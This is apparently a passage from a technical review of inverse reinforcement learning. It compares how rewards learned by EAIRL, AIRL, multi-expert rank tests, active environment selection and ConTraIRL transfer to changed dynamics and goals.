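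On the disabled ant, a new policy trained on EAIRL's reward scored 348.4 ± 43.2, or 81 percent of the ground-truth score in the same study. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached 41 percent. In the maze, EAIRL scored −7.01 ± 0.61, about 1 point better than state-only AIRL and 2 points worse than the ground truth.

The empowerment term must have helped with transfer, because access to the action can't explain this success by itself. AIRL's state-action reward could also have represented a penalty on force, but it scored only 46.1 on the disabled ant, even though it imitated the expert on the healthy ant about as well as EAIRL did (645.9 versus 641.1). Qureshi and colleagues did not combine empowerment with a state-only reward, so we don't know whether the action was needed.

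The theory behind AIRL does not explain the result either. At the optimum in a deterministic environment, f equals the expert's advantage, r(s,a) + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s). If Φ is fixed, the learned reward must therefore be

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ[V\*(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V\*(s) − Φ(s)],

where s′ is the next state under the old dynamics. The extra terms reduce to a constant if empowerment and the expert's value function differ only by a constant, but there is no general reason for this. A goal in the corner of a maze has high value and low empowerment. In general, r′ still contains a shaping term based on the source environment, which is the same flaw that makes AIRL's state-action reward fail.

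Qureshi and colleagues offer a different explanation, that empowerment keeps the policy from settling too early into a narrow imitation of the expert. The discriminator then trains on more varied behavior, which could make the reward more useful to a new agent that starts out clumsy. This is plausible, but the evidence is five runs in each of two environments. EAIRL also needs another network and a suitable weight for the empowerment term.

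*BC-IRL* (Szot et al., 2023) also argues that rewards from maximum entropy IRL overfit the demonstrations. Its method updates the policy on the current reward, then changes the reward so that the updated policy predicts the expert's actions better. The method more than doubled the baselines' success rate in difficult generalization tests, but those tests changed the starting positions and goals rather than the dynamics.

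EAIRL's result is consistent with Theorem 5.2, by which a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. The theorem assumes that the ground-truth reward is state-only, but the ant's includes a penalty on force. That ground-truth reward therefore depends on the action, yet it is perfectly portable. Even with a state-only ground truth, the theorem does not rule out action-dependent rewards that transfer to some dynamics but not others, and the ant experiment tests only one change of body.

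### Watching the expert in two environments

Another route is to collect more informative demonstrations. Cao and colleagues note that with n states and k actions, a reward that depends on state and action has nk unknowns. One expert's policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The remaining n unknowns are the values of the states, and any choice of these values gives a reward that fits the policy.

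A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics adds another n(k − 1) numbers and only n new unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that the two policies determine the reward up to a constant if the environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that if two functions w and u satisfy

w(s) − γ₁E₁[w(s′)|s,a] = u(s) − γ₂E₂[u(s′)|s,a]

for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant. The subscripts refer to the two environments, which may also differ in their discount factors.

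Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test a computer can run. They write the equations as a matrix with one row per state-action pair and two columns per state. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

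The three-state example with S, A and B shows that two environments can still be too few. One expert acts under the original dynamics and the other acts with actions a and b swapped. The required rank is 5, but the actual rank is only 4. The experts' behavior shows that A is better than B, which rules out the shaped reward that misled the agent earlier. But both experts alternate between S and the other two states, so adding 0.9 to the reward in S and subtracting 1 in A and B changes neither policy.

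| Second environment | Rank | Needed | Reward determined up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b swapped in S | 4 | 5 | no |
| The same, and a lets the agent wait in A | 5 | 5 | yes |

The remaining ambiguity matters only in some target environments. If the agent can wait in S in the target, the altered reward gives 0.9 per step for waiting, or 9 in total, compared with 4.74 for going back and forth to A. The agent would therefore wait forever and receive zero reward under the ground truth. If the agent must still alternate in the target, the altered reward works. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for the weaker goal of transferring to a given target. Two experts are enough if observing a third expert in that target would reveal nothing more about the reward.

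The weaker test is important because some rewards are impossible to identify. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can determine the reward up to a constant if part of the state, such as the wind, changes regardless of what the agent does. A bonus for northerly wind, for example, never affects behavior. In a simulated grid with wind, experts beyond the fourth added no information, and the reward was still ambiguous. But a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new distribution of winds, since the agent couldn't control the wind there either.

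The experts can even share the same dynamics if their discount factors differ. Rolland and colleagues show that two such experts determine any state-action reward under the same condition that lets one expert determine a state-only reward. Where AIRL's state-only restriction is sufficient in theory, a second discount factor would therefore make it unnecessary. Cao and colleagues tested this with 10 states and 5 actions. From one expert with γ = 0.95, they learned rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. Adding an expert with γ = 0.25 recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

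All these results assume exact knowledge of the experts' policies, and the rank tests also require the transition probabilities. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) replaces the exact policies with a limited number of demonstrations. It gives one condition under which two experts with sufficiently different dynamics are enough for transfer to any dynamics, and another under which a single expert is enough for transfer to slightly changed dynamics. Disabling two of an ant's four legs is not a small change, so the single-expert result is unlikely to cover it.

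### Choosing which dynamics to query

Demonstrations take an expert's time, so it helps to choose environments where they will be informative. The method by Villin and colleagues chooses them during learning. For each available environment, it estimates how much the expert's policy would change if a given part of the reward changed. If the policy would not change, demonstrations there give no information about that part. The method then requests a demonstration in the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are most uncertain.

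Their guarantee covers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the worst loss of ground-truth value across the available environments is at most of order

d⋆ d_U / (nm),

ignoring logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent parts of the reward that the environments can reveal together, and d⋆ is a related number that accounts for noise in the demonstrations. If the method simply took the environments in turn, the guarantee would contain the number of environments instead of d_U, so redundant environments would make it worse.

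For a target environment outside the available set, the bound has a second term. This term is larger when good behavior in the target depends more on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. More demonstrations can't reduce it, but a better set of environments can.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, either from a set of ten dynamics or from only one of the ten. They used two kinds of set. In the first, all ten dynamics differ to a similar degree, while in the second, some are near-duplicates and others are very unusual. The table gives the largest loss across 1,000 new dynamics, multiplied by 100 (lower is better).

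| Method | Dynamics seen | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | several | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment-design method | several | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Taking the dynamics in turn | several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioral cloning | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
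| GAIL | one | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In both columns, IRL from one environment did worse than a cloned policy, even though the IRL agent could retrain under each new dynamics. The IRL reward could depend on the action, so it could have absorbed the source dynamics. GAIL did worst, and the researchers appear to have trained new policies on its learned reward too, which would make this further evidence against transferring GAIL's discriminator. Seeing several dynamics made a large difference in the evenly diverse set. The choice among them hardly mattered there, but it mattered more in the uneven set.

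In a second test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively without a warm-up worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The active method often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The expert wanders at random in an open maze of this kind, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding.

This method requires reconfiguring the environment and asking the expert to perform again, which is realistic for a driving simulator but not for a fixed archive of recordings. The guarantee also assumes that the learner knows how randomly the expert acts, although an extension allows for errors in this assumption. The experiments use small environments that a computer can solve exactly. Nobody has yet applied the method to a task like the ant, and Villin and colleagues leave neural-network rewards to future work.

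### Separate representations of dynamics and goals

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) uses larger simulated robots and changes the goal as well as the dynamics. The learner sees experts in several combinations of goal and dynamics, such as one goal on a slippery floor and another on a rough one. It must then handle a new combination whose goal and dynamics each appeared in the demonstrations, but not together.

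ConTraIRL trains two neural networks that turn each state into a list of numbers. One learns to give similar outputs for states with the same dynamics, whatever the goal, and the other does so for states with the same goal, whatever the dynamics. Both also separate the phases of a task, such as standing, walking and running. The reward for a new state is its similarity to expert states from the same phase and dynamics plus its similarity to expert states from the same phase and goal.

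ConTraIRL's reward takes the state, dynamics, goal and phase as inputs, but not the action, so it isn't state-only in AIRL's sense. AIRL is designed to remove the dynamics from the reward.

On new combinations, ConTraIRL reached 93 to 97 percent of the expert's score on four simulated robots, including the ant, compared with 89 to 92 percent for the next-best method. With a single network for both factors, the ant's score fell to 27 percent. ConTraIRL's lead was wider in simulated care tasks, such as feeding a person with obstacles in the way, where it succeeded 62 percent of the time and the runner-up 31 percent. When only the dynamics changed, as in AIRL's tests, ConTraIRL did no better than an earlier method from the same group that uses one shared representation.

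The separation is also incomplete. Small classifiers that Gui and colleagues trained on the dynamics network's outputs still identified the goal 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

ConTraIRL needs much more information than AIRL. The environment must provide labels for the dynamics, goal and phase, and the learner trains in the target environment while it is still learning the reward. It also receives some expert states from the target, by default 20 percent of the states in one demonstration. On the half-cheetah, cutting this share to 10 percent lowered the score from 95 to 53 percent of the expert's, and cutting it to 5 percent lowered the score to 27 percent. With no expert states from the target, as is the case for AIRL on the disabled ant, ConTraIRL reached only 4 percent.
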